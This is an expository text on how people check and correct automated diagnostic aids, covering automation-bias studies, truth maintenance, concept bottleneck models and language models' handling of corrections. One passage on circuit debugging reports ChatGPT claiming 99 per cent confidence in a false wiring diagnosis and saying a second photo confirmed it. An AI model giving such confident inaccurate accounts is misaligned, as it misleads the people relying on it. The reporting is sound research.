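Mosier and colleagues found that pilots who described their decisions in the engine-fire trials were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been present. A pilot may honestly report that he confirmed a fire from signs that never appeared. For the same reason, an operator's own account after an accident is poor evidence of whether he checked the system's suggestion.

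The researchers made some pilots more accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. When they looked through the results afterwards, they found that pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. A sense of responsibility may lead people to check, or careful pilots may just tend to feel responsible.

Skitka gave students a much easier check. In a simplified flight simulation, they had to keep a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, watch four gauges and follow their progress on a map. About 40 of them had an automated aid that announced events and told them which button to press. They knew that the aid made mistakes and that the gauges and map were always right, so they could refute a wrong instruction with one look at the display. They still followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Only one student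 followed none, and 23 per cent followed all six.

Competition for the students' attention seems a better explanation for this than overrating the aid, since the joystick task never stopped. On average, the students estimated that the aid's instructions were right 82 per cent of the time, but the actual figure was 94 per cent.

In a second study with 144 students, Skitka told one group that they must verify every instruction, and the word "Verify" appeared beside each instruction for half of all participants. Neither measure significantly reduced the number of wrong instructions the students followed, nor did adding a second crew member. Students who were told they must verify and were also taught about omission and commission errors did better, but they still followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training.

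### Looking at a reading without registering it

If people can't reliably report what they checked, researchers have to record it. Manzey and colleagues recorded what 56 engineering students checked while running a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. Valves could leak or jam, and sensors could fail. Fourteen students diagnosed every fault themselves. The other 42 had a program that named the fault. For some groups, it also listed the necessary actions, or carried them out once the student agreed.

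The students could check a diagnosis against tank levels, flow rates and graphs of recent values. Each stayed hidden until the student clicked on it, and then appeared for ten seconds, so the log showed which readings each student had opened before ordering a repair. The researchers had also worked out which readings a student needed to tell whether each diagnosis was right. The simplest faults required two readings, and others required three or four. For the hardest faults, the student had to open two readings and make two changes to the system to see how it responded.

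All the students had learned the system in a session of four and a half hours and passed a test on its faults. Those with the program had been explicitly warned to check its diagnoses. While the program was right, they diagnosed almost every fault correctly, compared with about 91 per cent for the students who worked alone. On average, they opened 93.5 per cent of the readings needed to check the diagnoses. They checked the hardest faults least thoroughly. For these faults, students whose program carried out the repairs tended to open the readings but skip the changes to the system that checking also required, which took more effort.

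After 18 correct diagnoses, the program gave a wrong one, and 18 of the 42 students (43 per cent) followed it. Of the 14 students who worked alone, 13 diagnosed the fault correctly, so it wasn't especially hard. The share of students who followed the wrong diagnosis ranged from 36 to 50 per cent across the three versions of the program, but with only 14 students per version, this is weak evidence that the version mattered.

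Only 7 of the 18 had not opened all the necessary readings. The other 11 had opened every one, and the readings clearly contradicted the diagnosis. Students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had when the program was right, while students who missed it spent no longer than usual.

Manzey and colleagues suspected that many of these students had looked at the readings without taking them in. A short viewing time is only indirect evidence of this, so they ran another experiment, reported in *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010). It tested how 88 engineering students responded when the program in the same simulation gave a wrong diagnosis. As soon as a student accepted or rejected the diagnosis, the simulation stopped, and the researchers asked which readings the student had opened and what those readings had shown.

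Eleven students accepted the wrong diagnosis:

- Six had not opened all the necessary readings.
- Four had opened them all but could not correctly report what they had shown. Three of these said that the flow of nitrogen had been at its standard level, when in fact it had been much lower.
- One knew that the readings contradicted the program and followed it anyway, without being able to give a clear reason.

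Of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, only 4 could not recall all the necessary readings. Across the two experiments, 29 students followed a wrong diagnosis. Of these, 16 had opened everything they needed to refute it, so they would have passed an audit that counted the screens they opened.

The memory test leaves some doubt about whether the four students failed to notice the low nitrogen flow. A student might have noticed it, accepted the program's diagnosis anyway, and then remembered the flow as normal, much as the pilots remembered cues that weren't there. The questions came immediately after the decision, which left little time for this to happen, and the viewing times in the earlier experiment also suggest inattention. But four is a small number of people, and mouse clicks don't show where someone was looking.

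The difference matters for judging the operator as well as for preventing the error. Skitka's definition covers two kinds of commission error. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* calls following a system without checking weak automation bias, and following it despite known contrary evidence strong automation bias. According to the article, the weak form is plausibly a kind of negligence. The four students don't fit either description, because they consulted the evidence and apparently still didn't know what it was. Ordering them to check would not have helped, since they had already opened the readings.

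Seeing the program fail early helped students avoid following a wrong diagnosis later. The program gave half of the 88 students a wrong diagnosis at the start of their session. Only 2 of these 44 followed the wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with 9 of the other 44. In the longer sessions, students who had seen the early failure slowly regained their trust in the program but kept checking it. They opened 97 per cent of the necessary readings, compared with 92 per cent for students who had not seen it fail.

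The kind of failure operators experience in training may matter, because experiencing missed alarms may not teach them that a diagnosis can be wrong. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) let some of their 24 participants experience missed alarms during training and only told the others that failures might happen. Those who experienced missed alarms later made fewer omission errors, but they did not check the program's diagnoses any better or make fewer commission errors. The study had too few participants to settle the matter.

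The students in these process-control experiments had a few days' experience at most, but a research review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), found that experts as well as beginners monitor automation insufficiently, and that simple practice doesn't cure this. It happens when other tasks compete for the operator's attention. The students had two such tasks, recording carbon dioxide values every minute and responding to an icon that appeared at random. An operator with nothing else to do might take in more of what he sees, but few operators in control rooms or cockpits have only one task.

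### Checking a circuit with a chat assistant

In the capsule simulation, the readings were correct and operators could see them with one click. Operators who consult a language model may have to collect the evidence themselves, and may then ask the same model to interpret it. Hu and Ash (2026), in *Chat Debugging*, show how this can go wrong. They analysed 17 chat logs from third-year engineering students at Oklahoma State University who had chosen to use a language model in a laboratory exam. Each student had 30 minutes to find and fix a fault that the teachers had put into an electronic circuit or its test setup.

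The models did fairly well overall and could name the true cause among their first suggestions. Almost all of their factual errors came after they analysed a photograph. In 7 of the 17 logs, the student had uploaded a picture of the circuit, and the models often had trouble working out which wire went where. In one case, ChatGPT wrongly placed a clip on the positive supply rail because the clip covered the plus sign in the picture.

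Another student took a measurement of an amplifier that appeared not to amplify. The circuit board was wired correctly, but the oscilloscope, the instrument that displays voltages, was set incorrectly. An oscilloscope probe can pass on the whole signal or a tenth of it, and the oscilloscope has to be set to match. With the wrong setting, an amplifier that makes a signal ten times larger can appear to leave it unchanged.

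ChatGPT requested a photograph of the board. It then claimed, with a stated confidence of 99 per cent, that the student had used pins 5, 6 and 7 of the chip instead of pins 1, 2 and 3. In fact, the student had used pins 1, 2 and 3. ChatGPT invited the student to send a clearer picture, then claimed that the new photograph confirmed the problem and made three false statements about the wiring.

The second photograph was no more independent as evidence than the display in the pump example. The same model interpreted both photographs, and whatever made it misread one was likely to make it misread the other. The student could have refuted the diagnosis by finding pin 1 on the chip and counting from there, but that would not have revealed the real fault. To find it, the student could have touched both probes to the same point in the circuit, where they should have shown the same voltage.

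A correct suggestion also needs a test. ChatGPT gave one student four possible causes for a fault in an amplifier. The fourth, that the transistor lacked the resistors that set its working voltage, was right. Instead of testing it, he asked about the connections. ChatGPT replied that they seemed correct, but he went on suspecting them until his time ran out.

Some students couldn't take even the first step of a check by themselves. One asked the model what the output of their type of amplifier should look like. A student who has to ask this depends on the model for both the diagnosis and the standard for judging it. Another nearly discovered that a probe setting was wrong but confused the setting with the control for the screen's scale.

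Hu and Ash call their study exploratory. The 17 logs came from volunteers, and the analysis includes no comparison with students who worked without a model. The study shows how a check can fail with a chat assistant, but not how often this happens or whether the assistants did more good than harm.

### Physicians and the recovery data

A technician can sometimes settle a diagnosis with one measurement, but a physician checking a system's claim about which patients a drug helps has to compare many patients, because any one of them might have recovered without the drug. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether physicians would make that comparison in two online experiments with 223 physicians, 105 in the first and 118 in the second.

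Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly classified half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician chose whether to give the drug and then learned whether the patient had recovered. The classification was false, because the drug's effectiveness was the same in both groups. At the end, the physicians rated its effectiveness in each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the recovery rate with the drug minus the recovery rate without it.

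| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without the drug | 20% | 70% |
| Correct effectiveness rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Low sensitivity" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Average rating for "highly sensitive" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Average rating for "low sensitivity" patients | 51 | 47.2 |

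In both experiments, the physicians gave the drug more often to the "highly sensitive" patients and rated it as more effective for them. In the second experiment, they also judged that a useless drug had a substantial effect in both groups.

In the first experiment, the physicians' treatment choices made the evidence misleading. At the average treatment rates, a physician would see about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients recover, but about 14 of the 30 others. More of the first group recovered because more of them got the drug, but the difference looks like confirmation of the AI's classification. To test the classification, the physician had to compare only the treated patients, who recovered equally often in both groups.

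That can't explain the second experiment, where about 21 of 30 patients would recover in each group whatever the physician did. A physician had to compare treated patients with untreated ones to discover that the drug was useless. In the "highly sensitive" group, the average physician left only six or seven patients untreated, which gave little basis for comparison. The other group allowed a better comparison, with about 11 treated patients and 19 untreated, but the physicians still gave the drug an average rating of 47 for that group.

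Vinas and colleagues point to a known illusion of causality. When people give a treatment often and patients recover often, the two frequently coincide, and it is easy to conclude that the treatment caused the recovery. In the second experiment, the more often physicians gave the drug to a group, the more effective they tended to think it was for that group. This was a correlation, however, and believing the drug worked may also have led them to give it more often.

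It isn't clear how much the AI contributed, because neither experiment included physicians who saw the same labels from a human source or saw no labels. Vinas and colleagues had already found the same pattern in members of the public, in experiments that didn't attribute the classification to an AI. In the first experiment, the physicians' attitudes to AI and their opinion of this system's reliability had no significant effect on how often they gave the drug. The physicians might have responded similarly to a label from a colleague or a printed guideline.

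The physicians also had some reason to defer to the classification. They had no medical knowledge of the invented disease and no patient histories, and nobody had told them that the system was untested. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that physicians learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to, and that this usually serves patients well. That is a fair defence of giving the drug mainly to the "highly sensitive" patients, but a weaker one of the ratings, because a physician could follow the classification and still notice that treated patients recovered equally often in both groups.

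Noticing it was hard because the outcomes arrived one at a time over 60 patients. A running table of recoveries, with separate rows for treated and untreated patients in each group, would have made the comparison much easier. The table would be informative only if physicians treated some patients against the system's advice and left others untreated. With real patients, a physician can't ordinarily withhold a recommended drug just to test the recommendation, so the evidence may have to come from a clinical trial.

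## Correcting an earlier answer and redirecting the diagnosis

When a check contradicts a suggestion, the operator doesn't know whether the mistake lies in an earlier answer, a rule or the system's list of faults. He usually can't repair a rule or add a fault during a session. He can correct an answer, provided he works out which one is false and the system then drops the conclusions it drew from that answer.

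### Suspecting an answer instead of the system

Suppose a pump runs for a minute or two after every start, and then its overload relay trips. The technician gives the system four inputs:

1. The shaft turns by hand.
2. The motor draws more than its rated current.
3. On the test bench, the relay trips at the current set on its dial.
4. The voltage is normal on all three supply wires.

The system suggests a faulty motor winding. The technician measures the winding's resistance and finds nothing wrong.

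The second input is false. The motor's rated current is 12 amps, and the technician's clamp meter showed 70, but he read it during the starting surge. Once the motor was up to speed, it drew 11 amps. The fault is in the relay's dial setting, which somebody had set to 8 amps, too low for this motor.

To find the mistake, the technician can first work out which of his answers the suggestion depends on. These are his answers about the shaft, the current and the voltage. The bench test isn't relevant, because the relay's state doesn't affect how much current the motor draws. He can then consider how he got each answer. He read the voltage from a steady display, but he judged the shaft by feel and read the current while the number was changing. He should recheck the shaft and the current first, which takes a few minutes.

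If colleagues have used the system successfully on this kind of pump for years, a mistake in today's answers is more likely than a faulty rule, because a faulty rule would affect every similar case. If the technician repeats all three measurements and gets the same results, he should start to suspect the rule or the list of faults.

A technician needs a better reason for changing an earlier answer than disliking the result. If he is sure the relay is faulty, he could alter one answer after another until the system produced that diagnosis. The log would then record his own conclusion as the system's.

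### Revise, restart or abandon

Input revision means changing or withdrawing an earlier input so that the system recomputes every conclusion that used it. This remedy takes the least work, since the technician repeats one measurement and changes one entry. But some systems may store the new entry without recomputing all of those conclusions. If the system records 11 amps and still lists the winding as faulty, the technician is worse off than before, because the inputs now look right but the conclusion doesn't follow from them.

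Restarting the session removes all the old conclusions, but the technician has to answer everything again. In the MYCIN consultation, that would have meant repeating as many as 43 questions. If he hasn't found the false answer, he may well copy it from his notes and get the same suggestion. Restarting can also erase the record of the first session, which the developers would need to find out what went wrong.

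Abandoning the system makes sense when the fault isn't on its list or one of its rules is wrong, because even correct answers won't lead to the right diagnosis. The technician then has to diagnose the fault himself or wait for a specialist, whose time is scarce. If he gives up too early, he loses the help of a good system because of one misread meter.

### How a program withdraws a conclusion

Jon Doyle of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed a method for dropping only the conclusions that a change affects. *Truth Maintenance Systems For Problem Solving* (Doyle, 1977) outlined the method, and Doyle published a full system in 1979. The program stores each conclusion with one or more justifications, each listing the inputs and other conclusions that support it. It keeps a conclusion as long as at least one of its justifications holds.

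For the pump, the program might store three conclusions:

| Conclusion | Stored justifications | After the technician withdraws input 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A. The impeller is clear | Input 1 | Unaffected |
| B. The relay works properly | Input 2, because a good relay trips on a real overload; or input 3 | Survives on input 3 |
| C. The winding is faulty | Inputs 2 and 4 together with conclusion A | Falls |

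When the technician withdraws the current reading, the program goes through these steps:

1. It marks input 2 as no longer believed.
2. It suspends every conclusion that currently rests on input 2, and every conclusion that rests on those. Here it suspends B and C.
3. It looks for a justification of each suspended conclusion that holds without input 2 or any other suspended belief. The bench test justifies B, so the program restores it. The program repeats this step until it can restore nothing more.
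4. It drops whatever is left, which is C.

The program has to suspend the conclusions before looking for other support, because otherwise two of them might justify each other without any measurement supporting either. For example, the program could infer that the motor is overloaded because a good relay has tripped, and that the relay is good because it tripped on an overload.

The technician measures the current again and enters 11 amps. The program still has the findings that the impeller is clear, the relay works and the supply is normal, so it can go straight to the relay's setting. A cruder program might undo its steps in reverse order until it reached the false input. Since the current was the second answer, this would also discard the correct results of the bench test and the voltage reading.

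A justification can also rest on the absence of a belief. For example, the program may assume that the pump is full of water as long as nobody has reported otherwise. If the technician reports that it is empty, the program drops the assumption and everything that followed from it.

Doyle also used the stored justifications to trace contradictions. The normal resistance reading contradicts conclusion C, which depends on inputs 1, 2 and 4. The program could immediately show the technician the three answers he had to work out for himself, which would save him far more effort in a session with 43 questions. The method can't identify which of the three is false. Doyle also allowed the program to treat its rules as beliefs, in which case the rule about windings would be suspect too.

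A later version makes it easier to compare different assumptions. De Kleer (1986), in *An assumption-based TMS*, labelled each conclusion with the sets of assumptions from which it follows. For the pump, the label of A is {1}, that of B is {2} and {3}, and that of C is {1, 2, 4}. The program finds what holds without input 2 by looking for conclusions with at least one set that doesn't include 2. It doesn't have to retract anything, so the technician can switch between trusting and distrusting the current reading as often as he likes.

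Lecture slides from TU Wien's *Foundations of Data and Knowledge-based Systems* list four conditions that these labels must meet. The conclusion must follow from each set in its label, and the label must cover every consistent way of deriving it. No set may contain a contradiction or an assumption that it doesn't need. For example, the set {1, 3} doesn't belong in the label of A, because input 1 is enough to derive A.

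Updating labels can take a lot of computation. Forty-three inputs can form almost nine trillion sets, and although most labels contain only a few of them, some grow very large. DeCoste (1991) proposed compressing a whole label into a single assumption to save work. Paulokat (1992), in *(A)TMS in Expert Systems*, wrote that the theory seemed to have great potential but that people who tried to use it in working programs ran into many problems.

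A small diagnostic system can correct an answer without stored justifications, because a modern computer can keep all the answers, change one and rerun every rule in a moment, or repeat a Bayes' rule calculation without the withdrawn answer. Stored justifications are still useful for showing the operator which conclusions changed and why. With either method, a correction takes full effect, but the operator first has to notice that the answer was false.

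### Correcting what an image classifier detected

An ordinary image classifier has no typed answers to revise, but concept bottleneck models, introduced by Pang Wei Koh and colleagues in 2020, let users correct intermediate predictions in a similar way. One part of the model, *g*, takes an image *x* and predicts features that people can recognise, called concepts. A second part, *f*, predicts the final answer from those concepts, so the full prediction is *f*(*g*(*x*)). A user can replace any value in *g*(*x*), and *f* recalculates the answer.

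For example, a model might misidentify a sparrow because it failed to detect the stripes on its chest. The user sees "striped chest" in the list of undetected features and marks it as present, and the model changes its identification. This user is correcting the model's mistake, unlike the technician with the clamp meter, who corrected his own.

Koh and colleagues found that such corrections made their models more accurate, but they made the corrections automatically, using the known right values. Researchers still commonly test the models this way, as in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026). In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), automatic corrections raised accuracy on bird pictures from 76 to 83 per cent. The corrections fixed 61 per cent of the model's errors but made 10 per cent of its correct predictions wrong. These tests show what users could achieve if they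 knew the correct features and always entered them.

Real users have gained less. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) asked 12 clinicians with dermatology expertise to diagnose ten pictures of skin conditions each. The model was right about seven of the ten. Seven clinicians changed features, 93 times in all, and the features mostly became more accurate. But these clinicians' diagnoses were right 78.6 per cent of the time, compared with 78.0 per cent for the other five.

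Clinicians changed the model's feature values 93 times, but only 14 of those changes altered its diagnosis. A clinician might correct a feature that matters a lot to a dermatologist but has little weight in the model. Some of the time, the clinicians were trying out different values to see how the model would respond, not correcting it.

The clinicians agreed with the model's first diagnosis 66 per cent of the time when they had changed a feature, and 82 per cent when they had not. Furby and colleagues took this as a sign that making corrections brought the clinicians' trust closer to the model's real accuracy of 70 per cent. But clinicians may have changed features mainly when they already doubted the diagnosis. Agreeing with the model about 70 per cent of the time also isn't much use unless clinicians disagree with it on the cases it gets wrong.

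Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, ran much larger tests, with 705 members of the public. One group judged whether emails were fraudulent, and the other told two species of sparrow apart. The researchers randomly assigned participants to four levels of help. Each person saw ten items, and those who had help from a model got a wrong answer from it on two of them.

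| Help from the model | Emails judged correctly | Birds judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Its answer | 81% | 79% |
| Its answer and six features | 83% | 82% |
| Its answer and six features that the participant could correct | 83% | 83% |

The last two rows are the fairest test of corrections, because the people who could make them were chosen at random. The ability to correct the features added nothing for emails and one percentage point for birds.

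Among participants who could correct the bird features, accuracy was 88 per cent on the items where they changed something and 79 per cent on the rest. For emails, it was 82 per cent with changes and 83 per cent without. The bird corrections were probably better, because people agree more easily on whether a sparrow has a white throat than on whether an email applies "time pressure". The people who made them may also have been more attentive, and may have chosen to correct birds they could see clearly.

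In both studies, about a third of the participants who could make corrections never made one. In the bird study, participants changed 33 per cent of the wrongly detected features and 5 per cent of the correctly detected ones. They were fairly good at choosing what to change, but they left most of the mistakes alone.

A correct change may also have little effect if the model relies on extra information about the image, which the values passed from *g* to *f* can carry even though the feature names don't describe it. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) found that models that relied less on this information tended to respond more to corrections. They gained more from an operator's right corrections and lost more from wrong ones.

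### Why a typed correction doesn't erase the first answer

Correcting an input is easiest with a language model. The technician types, "Sorry, the motor draws 11 amps, not 70," and the model usually changes its diagnosis. But this doesn't withdraw the first answer in Doyle's sense, because the model has no separate record of which conclusion rested on which answer. It generates each reply from the text of the conversation, which still contains the 70 amps and its own earlier paragraph about the winding, so it has to work out which earlier statements the correction cancels.

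*Learning to Forget* (2026) connects this problem to attention, the calculation by which a model relates each new word to the earlier ones. The calculation includes every earlier entry, and a standard model cannot switch off an outdated one. Telling the model to ignore old values helps only a little.

Researchers have studied the effect with lists in which later values replace earlier ones. In *Unable to Forget* (2025), models increasingly answered with outdated values as the number of updates grew. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) tested 39 models and found that more than 97 per cent of their wrong answers showed no sign of uncertainty. An operator who had corrected a reading several times would probably get no warning if the model used an outdated one.

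An old value can also keep influencing a model beyond its first reply after a correction. *Lost with a Map* (2026) measured how much eight models depended on the old and new values by hiding one mention at a time. Right after the update, all eight depended more on the new value. Four turns later, four no longer showed a clear difference, and the other four depended more on the old value. They may still have given the new answer, because a model can also pick up the new value from later parts of the conversation.

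### What happens to accuracy

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) had a simulated user give 15 models the same task, with the facts either all in one message or revealed one at a time. Performance fell by an average of 39 per cent when the facts came one at a time. The models often answered before they had enough information, filled the gaps with assumptions and then relied too much on those early answers.

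Nobody in these conversations retracted anything, so the 39 per cent drop doesn't measure the effect of a correction. But the study can help an operator decide whether to restart. On four of the six kinds of task, GPT-4o scored 93 per cent when it got the original instruction in a single message and 59 per cent when the facts came one at a time. Its score rose to 77 per cent if the user repeated all the facts at the end, and to 91 per cent if the user put the same list into a new conversation. Repeating the facts in the same conversation therefore recovered about half of the loss, and repeating them in a new one recovered nearly all of it.

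In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested corrections directly on newer models, using 414 tasks in programming, databases, arithmetic and the use of software tools. In one example, a user buying four bags of something suggests changing the number to two, then either confirms or rejects the change. Each model's score in the table below is a simple average over the four kinds of task.

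| Model | Corrected task in one message | Task in pieces, no change | Task in pieces, change confirmed | Task in pieces, change rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 92% | 64% | 60% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 98% | 63% | 46% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93% | 62% | 62% | 59% |
| All eight models tested | 91% | 55% | 50% | 47% |

Most of the loss again comes from spreading the task over several messages. A confirmed change lowers performance by another five or six points on average, but two questions that change nothing lower it by more than four, so the correction itself accounts for only about one point. Rejected changes lower performance more. If an operator wonders aloud whether the current was really normal and then decides that it wasn't, the discarded idea may still affect the diagnosis.

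The averages hide large differences between models. Claude Sonnet 5's score did not drop when the user confirmed a change. Gemini 3.7 Flash lost points mostly in programming, where its score fell from 99 to 44 per cent after the user had asked for a different function name. An operator can't assume that a newer model will handle corrections well, or that a model will handle them equally well in every kind of work.

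Corrections lowered scores even within a single message. The eight models averaged 85 per cent when the user stated the old value and then replaced it, compared with 91 per cent when the message contained only the new value. Editing a reading before sending it is therefore safer than adding a correction below it.

### Restarting, or removing part of the conversation

A model may also assume something the operator never stated. *Clarification Is Not Correction* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for help with a memo for "tomorrow's review". The model assumes the review is a board meeting. The user then explains that the memo is for engineers who want to know why a launch failed. The model adds the causes of the failure, but the memo still reads like a presentation to the board.

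Lin and colleagues tested two older models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, on writing, planning and programming tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 50 per cent of cases when the clarification came first and 43 per cent when the ambiguous request came first, although both conversations contained equivalent information. For Flash, the figures were 55 and 46 per cent. Traces of the abandoned interpretation were most common in programming, where an early assumption can shape the whole program. Explicitly cancelling the earlier interpretation reduced these traces. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored all the answers, including its own, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain.

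A diagnosis may resemble a program in that correcting one value doesn't necessarily correct everything based on it. If the model has built a repair plan around a faulty winding, changing 70 amps to 11 in the first line may leave the order of the steps, the spare parts and the warning about rewinding the motor unchanged. The operator should ask for a new plan instead of an amended one.

He could also try removing the model's earlier replies and keeping his own messages. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested this by replacing each earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged" and having the model write its final answer again. Of 595 conversations that had ended in failure, 303 now succeeded, but 195 of the 1,329 successful ones failed. The success rate rose from 69 to 75 per cent. Some of the changes were probably due to chance, because repeating an experiment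 didn't always give the same result.

Earlier replies sometimes contain work that the model still needs. The effect of removing them depended on the model and the task. Removal helped a lot with calls to software tools, but it made results worse on programming, and for DeepSeek V3.2 it made them worse overall. An operator who starts a new conversation should therefore carry over any intermediate results he has checked, as well as his corrected measurements.

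Developers may be able to reduce the problem. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that models perform worse in these conversations because they misjudge what the user wants, not because they lack the ability to do the task. The paper's method for correcting this misjudgment significantly reduced the drop in performance. Chen and colleagues trained four models to answer a long conversation as they would have answered the complete, up-to-date task, which raised accuracy by an average of 11 points. None of these experiments used equipment faults or patients, and most of the users were simulated, so the size of the problem in real diagnostic work is unknown.

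*DeltaLogic* (2026) sets a standard closer to Doyle's. It changes one premise of a logic problem and tests whether a model updates the conclusions that should change and keeps the others. In the pump case, a model that drops the faulty-winding diagnosis but also discards the relay's passing bench result may send the technician back to repeat that test.

### Seeing what the system is doing and redirecting it

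In *How to make automated systems team players*, Christoffersen and Woods (2002) set out two conditions that designers should meet from the beginning. The first is observability, which means that users can see what the system is doing and what it will do next, in relation to the state of the process. The second is directability, which means that users can easily redirect the system when they recognise a need to step in. Christoffersen and Woods argued that many combinations of people and machines perform adequately only because the people find ways to cope with software that gives them little information.

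A system can meet one condition without the other. A sepsis program might draw a three-day-old laboratory value from the patient's record and display it beside the risk score. If the nurse can see the date but can't replace the value, she can spot the error but not correct it. With a chat assistant, the technician can redirect the diagnosis in ordinary words at any time, but he can't see whether the old reading still influences the answer. He could ask the model which facts it used, but its reply would also be generated text and might not match what affected the diagnosis.

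For the pump, a system that met both conditions would list the four inputs beside the suggestion and mark the three that the suggestion depends on. Before the technician withdrew the current reading, the system could show him that it would drop its conclusion that the winding is faulty but keep its conclusion that the relay works. De Kleer's labels already contain that information. The system could also show its next question to let him see whether the correction had changed the direction of the diagnosis.

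Letting people see and change the features a system uses doesn't guarantee that they will correct them. In a study by Bogani and colleagues, participants could see every feature and change it with a click, but a third never did. Operators are more likely to correct a value if they have reason to doubt it, such as an old date or a reading they took in a hurry. Designers can display those reasons too.

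Designers can apply the same idea to a language model by keeping the operator's inputs in a list outside the conversation. When the operator changes an entry, the software starts a new conversation with the updated list, without the old value. The operator can see exactly which facts the model has received, though not how it uses them. In tests by Chen and colleagues, models scored far higher with a complete, corrected message like this than after a correction in the middle of a conversation.

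## Measuring whether operators can tell good suggestions from bad ones

Operators' acceptance rate is the easiest measure to collect because the software already logs which suggestions they accept. A technician who accepts everything clearly isn't filtering, but a lower acceptance rate doesn't show better oversight unless the rejected suggestions were wrong.

Suppose three technicians each review the same 100 suggestions about pumps, of which 90 are right and 10 are wrong. The first rejects 6 of the wrong ones and 9 of the right ones. The second has lost patience with the system and rejects 15 at random, usually including only one or two wrong ones. The third rejects 15 right suggestions and accepts all 10 wrong ones. All three have an acceptance rate of 85 per cent.

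A high acceptance rate is no better as a goal, because operators may be accepting wrong suggestions along with right ones.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on how people use AI advice. Eight reported how often people agreed with the advice, and eight how often people switched their answer after seeing it. Neither figure shows whether people were right to agree or switch. Sixteen reported the accuracy of the final decisions, which is more useful but depends heavily on how good the advice was. If a system is right 95 per cent of the time, an operator who accepts every suggestion without checking it will also be right 95 per cent of the time.

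A score for appropriate reliance can rise even when people don't override wrong advice more often. In an experiment described in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to the advice raised a combined score of this kind by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0 per cent of cases without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them. The score rose because participants accepted more of the right advice, and there was no evidence that they had become better at telling right advice from wrong.

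### Sensitivity and response criterion

Woods proposed using signal detection theory to describe how an operator filters suggestions. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, applied it to cockpits, control rooms and automated factories, where a machine raises an alert and a person checks the data, then confirms or dismisses the alert. The theory gives two measures. Sensitivity is the operator's ability to tell right suggestions from wrong ones. The response criterion is how much evidence they need before accepting or rejecting a suggestion, given the consequences of each kind of mistake.

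Signal detection theory assumes that each suggestion seems doubtful to the operator to some degree. Wrong suggestions seem more doubtful on average, but some right ones seem more doubtful than some wrong ones. On a graph, the levels of doubt form two overlapping bell curves of the same width, one for right suggestions and one for wrong. Sensitivity is the distance between the curves' centres, and the criterion is the level of doubt above which the operator rejects a suggestion.

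Calculating both requires only two proportions, H and F. H is the share of wrong suggestions that the operator rejects, and F is the share of correct suggestions that the operator rejects. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the centre. Its value is 0 for 50 per cent, about 1 for 84 per cent and about −1 for 16 per cent.

sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

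response criterion: c = −[z(H) + z(F)] ÷ 2

Sensitivity is the difference between the two converted rejection rates. The criterion is their average with the sign reversed, so a positive value means the operator is reluctant to reject.

The first technician rejected 6 of 10 wrong suggestions and 9 of 90 right ones, so H is 0.6 and F is 0.1, which convert to 0.25 and −1.28. His sensitivity is therefore about 1.5 and his criterion about 0.5. For the technician who rejects at random, H and F are equal on average, so the sensitivity is zero.

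Ten wrong suggestions are too few for a firm estimate. If the first technician had caught one more, his sensitivity would be 1.8, and if he had caught one fewer, it would be 1.3. A plant with a good system may need months to collect enough wrong suggestions to measure anyone. It also has to find out which accepted suggestions were wrong. A log of acceptances and rejections doesn't show this, and the plant may not learn of an error until the pump fails again. To find these errors, a specialist can re-examine a random sample of cases, including the accepted ones.

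According to *Fuzzy signal detection theory* (Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock, 2000), the main advantage of signal detection theory is that it measures accuracy and bias independently, whether for a person, a machine or both together. In its standard form, however, the theory sorts the true state of the world into two categories that don't overlap. A suggestion that correctly names a blocked impeller but wrongly recommends running the pump in reverse fits neither category, so the plant would have to score the diagnosis and the action separately.

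### Whether the overrides improve the results

An operator with good sensitivity can still make the results worse. If the technician had accepted all 100 suggestions, 90 cases would have ended correctly. Instead, he accepted 81 right suggestions and rejected 6 wrong ones. Assume that he diagnosed those 6 cases correctly himself, which makes 87 correct results. The total then depends on what happened to the 9 right suggestions he rejected:

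| What the technician does | Correct results out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 90 |
| Overrides 15, and all 9 wrongly rejected cases end in error | 87 |
| Overrides 15, and recovers 6 of the 9 | 93 |

The technician can recover a case by testing his own diagnosis, finding it wrong and returning to the system's. He breaks even if he recovers 3 of the 9. He might get 93 right on a shift with time for another measurement, but 87 on a busier one.

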